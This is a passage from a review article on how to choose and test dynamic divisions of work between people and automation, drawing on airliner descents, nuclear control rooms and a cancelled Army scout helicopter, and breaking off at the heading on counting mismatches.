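# Testing dynamic function allocation between humans and automation

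## What function allocation is, and what a test of it must show

Function allocation means assigning the functions in a job to people and machines. A function is any activity the job needs to reach its goals, such as holding an airspeed or answering air traffic control. Researchers have looked for systematic ways to allocate functions since the early 1950s, first in aviation and later in process plants, military systems and cars.

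An airliner's descent is a convenient example because the pilot and the automation can divide the flying in several ways. The flight management system, a computer that holds the planned route, calculates where to begin the descent and what path to follow through a series of waypoints, some with altitude or speed restrictions. It converts that path into targets for heading, altitude and speed. The autopilot and autothrottle (together, the autoflight system) then move the control surfaces and set the engines to meet the targets. The pilot can leave all the targets to the computer or set some or all of them by hand. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on work that ended in 2010, Johnson compares four such divisions, from highly automated to mostly manual. In all four, the pilot operates the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes, because the aircraft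 has no automation for them.

Suppose the computer is managing the path and an unexpected tailwind pushes the aircraft above it. The automation lowers the nose, and the aircraft speeds up. When it is 10 knots over the planned descent speed, the message "DRAG REQUIRED" appears, and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. If that fails and the aircraft ends up more than 400 feet off the path, the autoflight system changes to a mode that holds the speed instead of following the path, even if there are altitude restrictions ahead. The pilot must then tell the controllers that the aircraft cannot comply. Limits like these are the automation's boundary conditions, beyond which it can no longer do what it was designed to do and the pilot has to take back some of the work.

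A static allocation is a division of work that designers fix and that doesn't change in operation, while a dynamic allocation can change during the work. Johnson describes a middle course between a wholly rigid scheme and one in which any function can move at any time. In it, designers prepare a set of allocations and the team picks among them as the situation requires.

In adaptable automation, the person decides when to change the division of functions, as when a pilot takes over the altitude targets. In adaptive automation, the machine makes that decision. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US Air Force, gives the example of a ground-collision system in fighter aircraft that takes the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit terrain. The switching rule specifies when functions are reassigned and whether the person or the machine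 decides.

Taskwork is the activity that acts directly on the job's goals, such as slowing the aircraft. Teamwork is the extra activity needed when taskwork is divided between the pilot and the automation, such as typing a new route into the computer, reading the display to see which mode is active, and checking that the machine is using the right data. A pilot flying alone by hand would do none of this teamwork.

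Authority over a function belongs to whoever is assigned to carry it out, and responsibility belongs to whoever must answer for the outcome. The two often belong to different agents. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the crew picked the wrong one of two waypoints that shared a one-letter label, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The computer had authority over the flight path, but the pilots were still responsible for keeping clear of the terrain, and they were not checking the path closely enough to do so. Johnson treats such a mismatch as a fault in the allocation, because it leaves a person with a duty to monitor that nobody has written down or made time for.

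### The Fitts list and levels of automation

The oldest method of allocation uses a list of what people and machines each do better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up this list for the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could go through a job function by function and assign each one to whichever did it better.

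The entries have become outdated as machines have changed. The method of comparing capabilities has lasted longer, but its gaps are a more serious problem than its age. As Johnson points out, the method does not address whether the functions left to the person form a coherent role, who answers for the result, or how the person and the machine will interact. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a further complaint, made in 1985, that such methods need large quantities of human performance data, calibrated to each new design, and that nobody has this data. They see no prospect of anyone collecting it now.

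Levels of automation replace the either/or choice with a scale. The best-known version, published by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to implement. At level 3 the computer suggests an option, which the person may ignore. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person what it will do in time for them to stop it. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. A scheme from 2000 applies such a scale separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated in acquiring information but barely automated in choosing an action.

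### The dispute over levels

Critics object that both the list and the levels treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that counting up who does what misses the real effect of automation. They said that it changes the nature of the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to what is left. They thought the more urgent problem was how to make people and machines get along.

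Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues extended this criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's activity without changing anything else. They also deny that the levels form a proper order. A machine may be free to act without permission but poor at looking after itself, and it is unclear whether that puts it high or low on the scale. They quote a 2012 task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels altogether because a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and each can have a different allocation at a given time.

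Kaber and Endsley, who had built level schemes of their own, replied in 2018. According to the National Academies' summary, they made four points. Levels give a definite meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous". They let experimenters measure how automation affects performance, workload (how heavily a job's demands draw on a person's capacity) and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). Levels can also change over time, and they describe a choice that every designer has to make anyway.

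There is some evidence for the claim about measurement. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people worked on a dynamic control task under different levels of automation. Automating the execution of the task helped most in normal operation but harmed recovery when the automation failed. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Having the person and machine generate options jointly was worse than having either do it alone. Finding these differences required a way to specify which part of the task the machine performed.

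Practitioners have been less impressed by levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report on flight path management, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots select autopilot, autothrottle and other systems independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale. Kaliardos (2022), of the US Federal Aviation Administration, makes the same point in *Enough Fluff* about the six levels that the car industry uses. Even a coarse breakdown of driving gives 24 functional states, without specifying which of them the machine handles, and six levels are too few to distinguish them.

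The National Academies report overstates the case when it describes Kaber and Endsley as having refuted their critics. They do rebut the charge that levels must be static, since Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, says the level for a given task can shift as needs dictate. But Dekker and Woods were objecting to scales of who does what, and a scale that allows shifts is still one of those. Kaber himself is more modest. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) asks for much more detailed accounts of how people respond at each level, and recommends using levels alongside several rival methods. For testing, this can reasonably be read to mean that a level can label one function at one moment, and so define a condition in an experiment, but cannot substitute for the result.

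### Why a capable machine does not make a capable team

In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, in Japan, while its autopilot was doing what its active mode required. During the approach the first officer had accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed and told him, but the first officer left the mode on and pushed the control wheel forward to continue descending. His push moved the elevators to lower the nose, while the autopilot controlled the thrust and trimmed the horizontal stabiliser to raise it. He felt strong resistance in the column but did not know that it came from the autopilot, which had no mechanism for disengaging in response to his push. Johnson counts the function allocation among the causes, along with the interface design, because the allocation gave the pilot no coherent picture of how the work was split.

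Teamwork between people and automation also causes less dramatic problems. In a survey that Johnson cites, more than half of the pilots of highly automated aircraft agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. Instead of flying by hand, they were reprogramming the computer, often during arrival and approach, when they were already busiest.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the general pattern in 1983 as the ironies of automation. As automation becomes more advanced, the person's remaining contribution becomes more crucial, because the tasks left are the difficult ones. That person also gets less practice at the manual skills and is likely to face a heavy workload when taking over. Monitoring is poor preparation for this, because people who only watch a process tend to lose track of it. The National Academies found that intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person partly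 involved, improve situation awareness, but not enough to solve the problem.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, tried to measure the trade-off statistically by pooling 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on later stages of a task or operates at a higher level within a stage. More automation went with better performance in routine work, but it also made people more dependent on the machine, so performance could be worse when the machine failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

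Jamieson and Skraaning noticed that only four of the 18 experiments behind the finding used anyone other than students. They compared those four with their own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was perfectly positive in one of the five experiments, zero in three and strongly negative in one. In the nuclear study, situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Only one of the five, with air traffic controllers, measured performance on the main task after a return to manual control, and it found no relationship.

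Five studies are too few to overturn the lumberjack effect, and findings of no effect in small samples of experts may hide real differences. Still, the lumberjack effect is well supported only for laboratory tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. Evaluations of an allocation for professionals have to measure performance separately during routine work and when the automation fails, because the literature does not support inferring one from the other.

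### Three questions that a test may answer

The most basic question is whether an allocation is workable. Under *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), each party must be capable of every function it receives, and of all of them together, including teamwork. The second condition is easier to overlook. A pilot may be able to lower the flaps, answer a controller and retype a route, but not all three in the same minute. Analysis on paper can reveal some of these problems, but according to the article, many appear only in detailed simulation or real operation, especially where one party's actions quickly affect the other's.

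Deciding whether one allocation is better than another requires a measure. Johnson complains that the usual advice, that automation should be a "good team member" and "not clumsy", is too abstract to help designers choose between two similar designs. The measure also depends on what "better" includes. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) builds on the view of Roth and colleagues that allocation is fundamentally the exploration of trade-offs among alternatives, and adds trust and job design to those trade-offs. If the lumberjack effect holds for the task, the ranking of two allocations may reverse between normal operation and a failure.

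A test must also show whether the change from one allocation to another is safe and well timed. The change can be dangerous even when each allocation is workable and is the better one in its own conditions. A pilot who takes over the vertical path 400 feet too high needs to know at once how fast the aircraft is going, which restrictions lie ahead and which mode is active, none of which the pilot was managing a minute earlier. Johnson notes that dynamic allocation alters both what people must attend to and what actions are open to them, so every change reduces predictability somewhat. In 2022 the National Academies still listed as research questions when such transitions should occur, who should activate them and how they should happen. With four allocations in the cockpit, there are twelve possible changes to test, and any of them could come at any point in the descent.

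## Choosing which allocations to compare

The number of possible allocations grows quickly with the number of functions. If either the pilot or the computer can set each of the three flight targets in a descent (heading, altitude and speed), there are eight possible allocations and 56 possible changes from one to another. Ten such functions give 1,024 allocations. Designers can't test them all, so they need a short list. They can discard most allocations on paper as impossible or plainly bad, but making sure the good ones get onto the list is harder.

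### Price's decision matrix

Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) set out a detailed procedure for the initial selection in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The procedure centers on Price's decision matrix.

With the matrix, a designer judges separately how well a person and a machine would perform each function. Simpler comparisons rest on the mistaken assumption that a machine must be good at whatever people are bad at. People and machines are both good at sorting objects by size at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing several competing values.

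The matrix plots each function as a point in a square, with human performance on the horizontal axis and machine performance on the vertical axis, both running from unsatisfactory to excellent. Functions in a strip along the bottom go to the person by default because a machine would perform them unacceptably, and those in a strip up the left side go to the machine because a person would. Everywhere else, both would be acceptable, and the function normally goes to whichever would be substantially better. Near the diagonal the two are about equally good, so designers can decide on other grounds, such as cost, the workers' preferences or whether a proven design already exists.

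The two strips overlap in the bottom left corner, where neither the person nor the machine performs acceptably. Pulliam and colleagues place aircraft piloting in the early days of flying there. They advise redesigning such a function and including it in the system only as a last resort. In practice, designers split it into smaller functions, define it differently or look for another engineering solution, and then start again. Splitting can work because the person and the machine may fail for different reasons. If a function needs both a response too fast for a person and a judgment that no machine can make, the machine may be able to respond first and leave the judgment to the person.

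A panel of engineers and human factors specialists (who study how people work with equipment) takes the functions one at a time. They first ask whether automation is mandatory because the conditions would harm a person, the task is beyond human abilities, or the law or a safety policy requires it. If it is, they check that automation is feasible. They then repeat both steps for human control, which may be mandatory because of a law or a labour agreement, or because people must be able to decide what the plant produces and when to shut it down. The panel needs to compare how well people and automation would perform only for the functions that remain.

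Each round involves several hundred decisions, so the panel spends only a few minutes on each, and the chair decides if the members cannot agree. Pulliam and colleagues wanted the first pass to be quick and permissive because a stricter one follows. In the second pass, the panel checks whether the operator can meet the mental and physical demands, will have enough information to follow what the plant is doing, and will find the job satisfying. It also checks whether the cost is acceptable and whether the planned training and staffing are adequate. Functions that fail go back for redesign.

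The matrix is less quantitative than it looks. Its axes have no numbers, because each combines many variables that nobody knows how to scale, and without numbers the boundaries between regions have no fixed position. The method relied on expert judgment throughout, because data on human performance were lacking here too, especially for the mental tasks that make up most control-room work. The matrix is therefore much better at eliminating allocations than at ranking them. Experts will probably agree that nobody should stand in a high-radiation area to turn a valve, but if they disagree about which side of the diagonal a function belongs on, the matrix cannot resolve the disagreement.

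### What the matrix leaves out

Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Functional allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, call the 1983 report by far the most detailed guidance on allocation. They object that it and most later methods compare the abilities of individuals and neglect teamwork. When designers give a function to a control room crew, they assume that the crew will work well together. A crew whose members distrust each other or have a poor leader may do much worse than the analysis predicted, and the later checks would not reveal this because they do not cover teamwork. Adding a machine makes the problem worse, because it does not respond to leadership or appeals to team spirit, and people communicate with it less easily than with each other.

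This criticism of the matrix is fair, but it is a little too harsh as a criticism of the rest of the 1983 report, which describes a good example of failed teamwork. An automatic controller keeps the coolant in part of a reactor at a set level. When a small leak begins, the controller replaces the lost coolant from the reserves, so the operator may not notice anything until an alarm sounds. The operator then responds first by increasing the flow from the reserves, which are already empty. A designer could have put both functions in the right region of the matrix and still produced this failure. To prevent it, Pulliam and colleagues require that the operator know the automation's actions and goals, and that the automation receive information about the operator's actions.

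They also sketch a design for adaptable automation, in which the operator decides, function by function, whether the automation takes control. The matrix cannot represent this because it plots each function as a single point with a single best owner. In a dynamic allocation, the best owner depends on conditions. A designer could plot the function once for each condition, such as holding the vertical path in the expected wind and in a strong tailwind. If the points fall in different regions, the designer has a reason to change the allocation between those conditions.

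The 1983 report partly does this. Its sample allocation for a ventilation system lists the states the system must handle, including normal operation, a fire and a radiation leak, and the transitions between them. But even a matrix plotted for every state would not include the burden of handing over. Nor would it show whether one person can do everything assigned to them at the same time, which *Requirements for effective function allocation* lists as a requirement.

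### Four activities for finding better candidates

In 2019 Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed how designers had approached function allocation, with highly autonomous machines such as drones in mind. Most of the documented projects had used a single method. They recommend combining methods to cover four activities: analysing the demands of the work, exploring different ways to distribute it, examining how the parties depend on each other, and exploring the trade-offs among the options. A project that does only one of these can easily go wrong. If it only compares workload, for example, it may find the best allocation on its list but miss a better one that was never listed.

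The first step is to find out what the work requires, whether a person or automation does it. In cognitive task analysis, researchers interview experienced operators about difficult incidents to learn what they noticed and how they made decisions. Cognitive work analysis maps the goals and constraints of the job. One of its products is an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram that connects high-level goals to the functions that serve them. The combined description of the work includes hard cases that a manual might leave out.

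*Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft* (Sushereba, Militello and colleagues) gives an example of what can happen when technology comes before this analysis. The US Army fitted infrared sensors to medical evacuation helicopters in Afghanistan to help pilots land in clouds of dust. The sensor was low on the landing strut, so pilots had to change how they landed to avoid breaking it, and the Army classed such damage as the most serious kind of accident. The Army had also not certified the sensor for flying the aircraft, so pilots could not use the picture to land in the dust. Many chose to fly without it. A few interviews about how pilots land would probably have exposed the problem with the strut.

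For the second activity, exploring alternatives, designers can use a contextual activity template. This is a grid of functions against work situations, marked to show which functions can occur in each situation. It suits a dynamic scheme because designers can consider a different owner for the same function in each situation. Designers can also use workload models to find candidates. *Task Analysis and Predictive Workload Modeling for Autonomous Aircraft* describes a project that used the Army's IMPRINT simulation tool to study the tasks shared by a two-pilot crew and pick out those an autonomous system could take over. Exploring alternatives produces a list of possible divisions. Designers who skip it are likely to compare the present crew with whatever division results from their new equipment.

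Elix and Naikar developed a method for work in which agents pass functions to one another as events demand, and nobody could write down every arrangement in advance. Their diagram of work organisation possibilities therefore shows which functions each agent could take on in each situation, without choosing among the allocations. Constraints such as who has the necessary skills and who can reach the controls limit what each agent can do. For the descent, such a diagram would list only the pilot for the flaps and speed brakes, but both the pilot and the computer for the three flight targets.

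The diagram matches how people adapt more closely than a fixed set of allocations does, but it makes testing harder because it marks only the limits of what could happen. The tester still has to choose which of the many arrangements within those limits to try. With a prepared set of four allocations, the tester knows what all the changes are.

The third activity is to examine how the parties depend on each other in both routine and unexpected conditions. In the case of the leaking reactor, the operator can safely ignore how the controller keeps the level steady during normal operation, so analyzing only those conditions would show little dependence between them. During a leak, however, the operator needs to know what the controller has already done before deciding what to do next.

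In the fourth activity, designers compare the options on everything that matters to the people who will use and pay for the system. This produces a trade-space, which is the set of options with their advantages, costs and risks. Designers who skip this step may choose the allocation with the lowest workload and learn later that it needs technology nobody can deliver in time. They may be right to reject an allocation that is best only in an emergency if the division of work is fixed, but in a dynamic scheme it may belong on the short list, because the switching rule could use it only during the emergency.

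### Interdependence analysis

The best-developed method for the third activity is interdependence analysis, which comes from Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson of the NASA report on the descent), Bradshaw and Feltovich. The analyst breaks a task into parts and lists the capacities each part requires, such as sensing something, making a judgment or operating a control. The analyst then compares alternative teams. In each, one party performs the task and the others support it.

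One colour shows whether the performer could do each part alone and reliably, alone but with some risk of error, only with help, or not at all. Another shows whether a supporter's help would improve efficiency, improve reliability, be essential, or be impossible to give. The analyst uses these entries to work out what each party must be able to observe about the other, what it must be able to predict, and how it must be able to direct the other's behaviour.

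The table below applies the method to the descent in an unexpected tailwind, using words instead of colours. The facts about the cockpit come from the NASA report, but the judgments about reliability are illustrative.

| Part of the task | Computer performs, pilot supports | Pilot performs, computer supports | What the parties need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the aircraft is too fast | Computer can do it alone. A check by the pilot adds reliability. | Pilot can do it but may miss it when busy. The computer's message adds reliability. | Pilot can observe the speed and the "DRAG REQUIRED" message. |
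| Extend the speed brakes | Computer cannot do it. The pilot's help is indispensable. | Pilot can do it alone. Computer cannot help. | Computer can direct the pilot's attention to the need for drag. Pilot can predict how the aircraft will respond. |
| Decide whether to stay on the path or hold the speed | Computer changes mode at 400 feet off the path, even with altitude restrictions ahead. The pilot's help is indispensable. | Pilot can do it alone. The computer's calculated path adds reliability. | Pilot can predict the change of mode, and can direct the computer by setting targets by hand. |
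| Tell the controllers that the aircraft cannot comply | Computer cannot do it. The pilot's help is indispensable. | Pilot can do it alone. Computer cannot help. | Pilot can observe the active mode and the next restriction. |

An allocation that gives the vertical path to the computer depends on the pilot in three of the four rows. The computer cannot operate the speed brakes, so Price's matrix would simply assign them to the pilot. The table also shows that this creates work for both, because the computer has to tell the pilot that drag is needed and the pilot has to watch for the message. To test the third row, an evaluator could let the aircraft drift 400 feet off the path with an altitude restriction ahead and see whether the pilot expects the mode change.

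A realistic analysis is much larger. *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a future US Marine Corps aircraft whose crew would launch a drone to find and strike targets. The analysis followed one mission from planning to the handover at the end and used 17 tables, each with two alternatives. The entries were then converted into design requirements. A dynamic scheme would need more tables because the entries change with conditions. For example, if the data link to the drone fails, a crew member who could support the drone before may no longer be able to.

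The last column of an interdependence table lists what the parties need from each other, but a particular display may not provide it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for checking this, grouped under five things a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, see matters from another's perspective and coordinate. One rule is that important signals should stand out even on a crowded display. Another is that a display should show current data beside past and expected values, which would help a pilot predict a mode change. The rules on adapting include deferring to people and making the machine no more assertive than necessary.

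The three researchers drew a first version of the rules from 120 articles and revised it after eight practitioners had used it on five designs. Thirteen more practitioners then each rated two technologies, scoring every rule from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied", and their comments led to another revision. This process made the rules easier to use but did not measure whether teams perform better with technologies that score well. A low score is also a poor reason to drop an allocation from the short list, because the fault may be in the display, which a designer can often repair without changing who does what.

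### The Army helicopter project

These ideas were applied most fully to the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, an armed scout helicopter the US Army was developing. Army helicopters normally have two pilots, one to fly and one to manage everything else. Sushereba and colleagues report that the Army wanted the new aircraft to be able to fly with two pilots, one, or none on board, depending on the mission. With none, people on the ground or in other aircraft would manage it remotely. The researchers had to work out what each crew would do and what the automation would have to do for them.

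*A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (Ernst, Militello and colleagues, 2019) described a method with five activities, starting with an analysis of the trade-space. A later version by Ernst, Militello and Roth has six activities, with the trade-space analysis last. Designers first represent the future world in which the system will operate, identify what the work will require people to think about and decide, and identify the demands of that world. These three activities produce design concepts. The designers then explore the interdependencies, model and simulate the concepts, and analyse the trade-space.

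The future world was hard to represent because neither the aircraft nor much of its technology existed. Sushereba and colleagues were wary of a known weakness in such exercises, where advocates of a new system become too confident that it will have only the effects they predict. They interviewed Army officials, read Army doctrine and wrote descriptions of the likely missions, including attack and reconnaissance. Experts and the programme's leaders then commented on the descriptions.

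To learn what the work would require of people, they interviewed Black Hawk and Apache pilots about challenging incidents and asked about future technologies and smaller crews. The new crews would have to conduct electronic warfare from a helicopter, but as far as they knew, nobody in the Army was doing this, so they interviewed a Navy specialist. An experienced pilot helped them construct an abstraction hierarchy, and they made contextual activity templates. They used this material to draw up sample crews for the attack mission.

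The team examined how people and automation depend on each other, and one member used IMPRINT to simulate the workload of present and future attack missions. For the trade-space, they designed a multi-day workshop in which experts and Army officials would judge each crew on a set of key factors. They expected the workshop to produce more specific recommendations on crewing, with the risks of each option and the technology it would need. The attack mission also became the case study for the six-activity version.

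The same group's *Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study* (Ernst, Militello and colleagues, 2020) addressed a related question. The Army wanted to know whether the crews of the scout helicopter and of a second new aircraft, built for long-range assault, could fly and fight without mental overload. The study concluded that the Army was on track to control this risk. It also warned that the crew would have extra work managing the automation, including supervising several levels of autonomy at once, and would have to direct drones launched in flight.

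That conclusion depends on new tactics and on the expected results of research programmes, some of which the Army had not yet begun. The study urged the Army to fund these programmes in full and to keep testing in simulators and in flight. The conclusion is a forecast of whether workload would be manageable, and it does not rank crews of two, one and none.

According to C4ISRNET's *Future Army recon helicopter will still need pilots, study finds* (2023), the research organisation Mitre estimated that full autonomy would fail to perform more than three-quarters of the tasks it studied by 2030, and would do little better by 2040. Mitre identified at least ten high-risk obstacles and 18 medium-risk ones. The forecast dates from 2023, and AI has advanced quickly since then. It also does not rule out an aircraft with nobody on board, because Mitre expected that people might supply the missing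 judgment remotely, and the Army's option with no pilots included remote operators.

The Army later cancelled the helicopter and, as C4ISRNET reported, decided to replace it with mostly unmanned capability. No operational crew ever flew it, so there is no service record against which to check the workload models or the experts' judgments, including on whether one person could have handled the attack mission. The cancellation is not evidence that the predictions about crewing and workload were wrong.

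## Measuring an allocation before anything is built

Testing every short-listed allocation with real operators would require building displays and software for each one. Some faults can be found much earlier, from a description of the work and who does what. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements that any division of work between people and machines should meet, based on problems found in operation and in earlier research. They did not try to identify the best allocation, because they assumed that none is best in every kind of operation. With Kim, they then defined eight measures for comparing allocations, a few of which need only a list of functions.

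### Five requirements and the problems behind them

Each party must be able to perform every function it receives. Designers often violate this requirement by automating everything they can and leaving the person whatever remains, which tends to be monitoring, a task people do poorly. Fitts suggested that machines should monitor people. Feigh and Pritchett point out a double standard. Engineers call a machine capable if it can carry out a function in the expected conditions, but with a human colleague they would also ask who is responsible for the result.

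Each party must also be able to perform all its functions together, even during a spike in workload such as a sudden change of route. Designers have to plan for these spikes, which don't show up in average workload.

The teamwork an allocation creates must also be reasonable. Most automation cannot tell when someone is too busy to talk, as a human colleague usually can, so it interrupts at bad moments.

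The allocation must support the dynamics of the work, meaning how events and actions affect each other over time. Suppose the pilot flies with the control column while the autothrottle controls the engines. Speed and pitch (the angle of the nose) are physically linked, so the pilot has to correct the pitch whenever the autothrottle changes the speed, even though a list would show these as two separate functions. People also need room to adapt, because operators tend to work around or stop using automation that requires a fixed sequence of steps.

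Finally, designers should choose the allocation deliberately and early. If a company discovers a fault in the division of work only after building the automation and its displays, a redesign may cost too much, and the company will try to compensate with procedures and training. This requirement concerns the design process, so measuring an allocation cannot show whether its designers met it.

### The eight measures

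Pritchett, Kim and Feigh present their measures in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014). An earlier version appears in the NASA report by Johnson, to which all three contributed. The measures start from a work model, which gives a structured description of the actions, information and goals in a job, regardless of who does what. The evaluator assigns each action to the person or the machine and adds the teamwork that the assignment creates. Some measures can be calculated from this alone, but others depend on when things happen. For those, the evaluator has to run the model as a simulation, in which a computer works through the actions in chronological order.

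| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Paper model or simulated run | In real operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Actions demanded of each party, their total duration, and periods when demand exceeds capacity | Paper gives the number of possible actions. Only a run shows the peaks. | Operators rate their own workload. |
| Coherency | Share of functions that one party holds completely, and conflicts where both parties try to set the same value | Paper for the share, a run for the conflicts | Interviews and surveys. Observers record conflicting actions. |
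| Mismatch of responsibility and authority | Functions that one party performs and another answers for, and the monitoring that results | Paper for the functions, a run for how often the monitoring occurs | Observers could record how often the responsible person checks the other party's work. |
| Interruption | Times the automation interrupts the person | Run | Observers count the interruptions. |
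| Boundary conditions | Occasions, or total time, when the automation is outside its limits | Run | Evaluators look for periods when the automation was outside its limits or missed its targets. |
| Human adaptation to context | Ways of working that the allocation fails to support | A judgment on paper, or a run if the simulated person can change ways of working | Surveys and interviews |
| Stability of the work environment | Share of the person's actions that the person did not predict | Run | Operators could report which demands they had expected. |
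| Mission performance | Results on the goals of the job | Run | Evaluators measure the same results directly. |

Johnson applied the measures to the four ways of dividing the work of the descent. In the highly automated allocation, which airlines were not yet using, controllers send their instructions straight to the computer by data link. In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer. In the mixed one, the computer manages the route over the ground while the pilot sets the targets for altitude and speed. In the mostly manual one, the pilot sets all the targets, though the autopilot and autothrottle still follow them.

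Workload depends on how hard each action is for the person, which designers rarely know at this stage. They can use taskload instead, which counts every action as one. Johnson lists the actions that each allocation may demand of the pilot. The lists total 26 actions for the highly automated allocation, 29 for the mostly automated one and 34 for each of the other two. These totals do not show how often an action recurs or how many fall in the same minute. Designers also cannot predict the effect of moving a function by adding or subtracting its actions. If the pilot already reads the altitude for another purpose, a new function that uses the altitude adds little work. Removing a function can even create a task if the pilot used to pick up necessary information while performing it.

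Johnson counts an interruption only if it occurs while the pilot is working through a checklist or the approach briefing. The harm each interruption does needs a separate judgment.

Some boundary conditions appear in the automation's specification. Evaluators can infer others when the automation works as specified and still misses its targets. In the cockpit, Johnson adds up the time the aircraft spends more than 400 feet from its planned path, and the time it spends more than 10 knots above or 15 knots below the commanded speed. A third total covers the time when meeting a restriction would require a faster descent than the aircraft can achieve or the computer's programmed limit allows. The speed measure is flawed because it also counts the time the aircraft needs to reach a new target speed, even though the automation is working properly.

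To assess adaptation, Johnson distinguishes three ways of working. An opportunistic pilot deals only with immediate needs, a tactical pilot follows procedures and checks at regular intervals, and a strategic pilot prepares for what is coming. The evaluator then asks which of these an allocation supports. In the two more automated allocations, the pilot programs the route with a keypad and screen, which suit a strategic pilot. The panel for setting the current targets suits a tactical one. Nothing in the cockpit suits an opportunistic pilot, who would have to gather the important information from several displays. After an unexpected instruction from a controller, a pilot may have too little time for the programming that the more automated allocations require.

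The stability measure separates two kinds of surprise. A pilot may not expect a new route at all, but expects a clearance to descend without knowing exactly when it will come. Evaluators calculate what percentage of the pilot's actions follow from each kind. In an adaptive scheme, a change of allocation that the machine starts could increase either percentage.

The measure of mission performance depends on the job. For the descent, Johnson uses the average engine thrust (as a stand-in for fuel), the time to land and the number of air traffic restrictions the aircraft breaks.

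### Calculating coherency

The coherency score indicates whether each party has a sensible role or a set of unrelated leftover functions. Johnson arranges the work of the descent in a hierarchy of 21 functions. The hierarchy has two goals at the top, one of which is to fly and land safely, followed by three priorities, such as keeping to flight rules, six general functions, such as managing the trajectory, and ten detailed ones, such as controlling airspeed. The score is the percentage of the 21 that one party, either the pilot or the automation, holds completely.

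| Allocation | Detailed functions (of 10) | General functions (of 6) | Priorities (of 3) | Goals (of 2) | Total (of 21) | Coherency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 67% |
| Mostly automated | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 71% |
| Mixed | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 67% |
| Mostly manual | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 76% |

In the highly automated allocation, the pilot and the automation share two of the general functions. They share management of the aircraft's energy, meaning its height and speed, because the pilot has to watch the vertical path closely. They also share communication, because the data link delivers the controllers' instructions to the computer but the pilot has to confirm them and still has to change radio frequencies. In the mostly automated allocation, the pilot does all the communicating, which adds one function to the count.

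The mixed allocation loses that gain elsewhere. The pilot now manages the vertical path while the computer manages the waypoints, so they share the trajectory and the count falls back to 14. This division is awkward because changes to the vertical path affect the route, and vice versa. The highly automated allocation scores no better because its designers would have automated the reception of messages but left the rest of communication with the pilot.

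Johnson had expected both the highly automated allocation and the mostly manual one to score well. When the highly automated one scored low, Johnson presented it as an example of what happens when designers automate whatever is technically possible without considering what that leaves to the person. This explanation is plausible, and a designer would certainly want to know about the split in communication. But Johnson offered the explanation only after the prediction had failed, so the result is weak evidence that the measure works.

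The percentages also depend on how the modeller draws the hierarchy. Pritchett's *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck* presents the same job with five general functions instead of six, for a total of 20. A single aircraft control function replaces the separate lateral route and energy functions, and one other function is renamed. If the pilot and the automation share aircraft control in all four allocations and nothing else changes, the scores become 65, 70, 65 and 80%. The order stays the same, but the gap between the top two doubles from about five percentage points to ten.

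Johnson concedes that the absolute values reflect the modeller's decisions as much as the allocation, but argues that comparisons within one model are still meaningful if each function in the hierarchy is a means to the one above it. The recalculated scores are consistent with this argument, since only their sizes changed.

The reply does not cover the judgments about who holds a function, which can change the ranking. In the highly automated allocation, the pilot monitors both the vertical path and progress along the waypoints. Johnson counts energy as shared because the pilot monitors the vertical path, but gives the trajectory entirely to the computer even though the pilot monitors the waypoints. If monitoring alone never made a function shared, the two most automated allocations would each gain one, and the totals would be 15, 16, 14 and 16. The highly automated allocation would then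 beat the mixed one, and the mostly automated one would tie for first. The best and worst scores differ by only two functions, so a second analyst should classify the functions independently before anyone relies on the ranking.

### Counting mismatches

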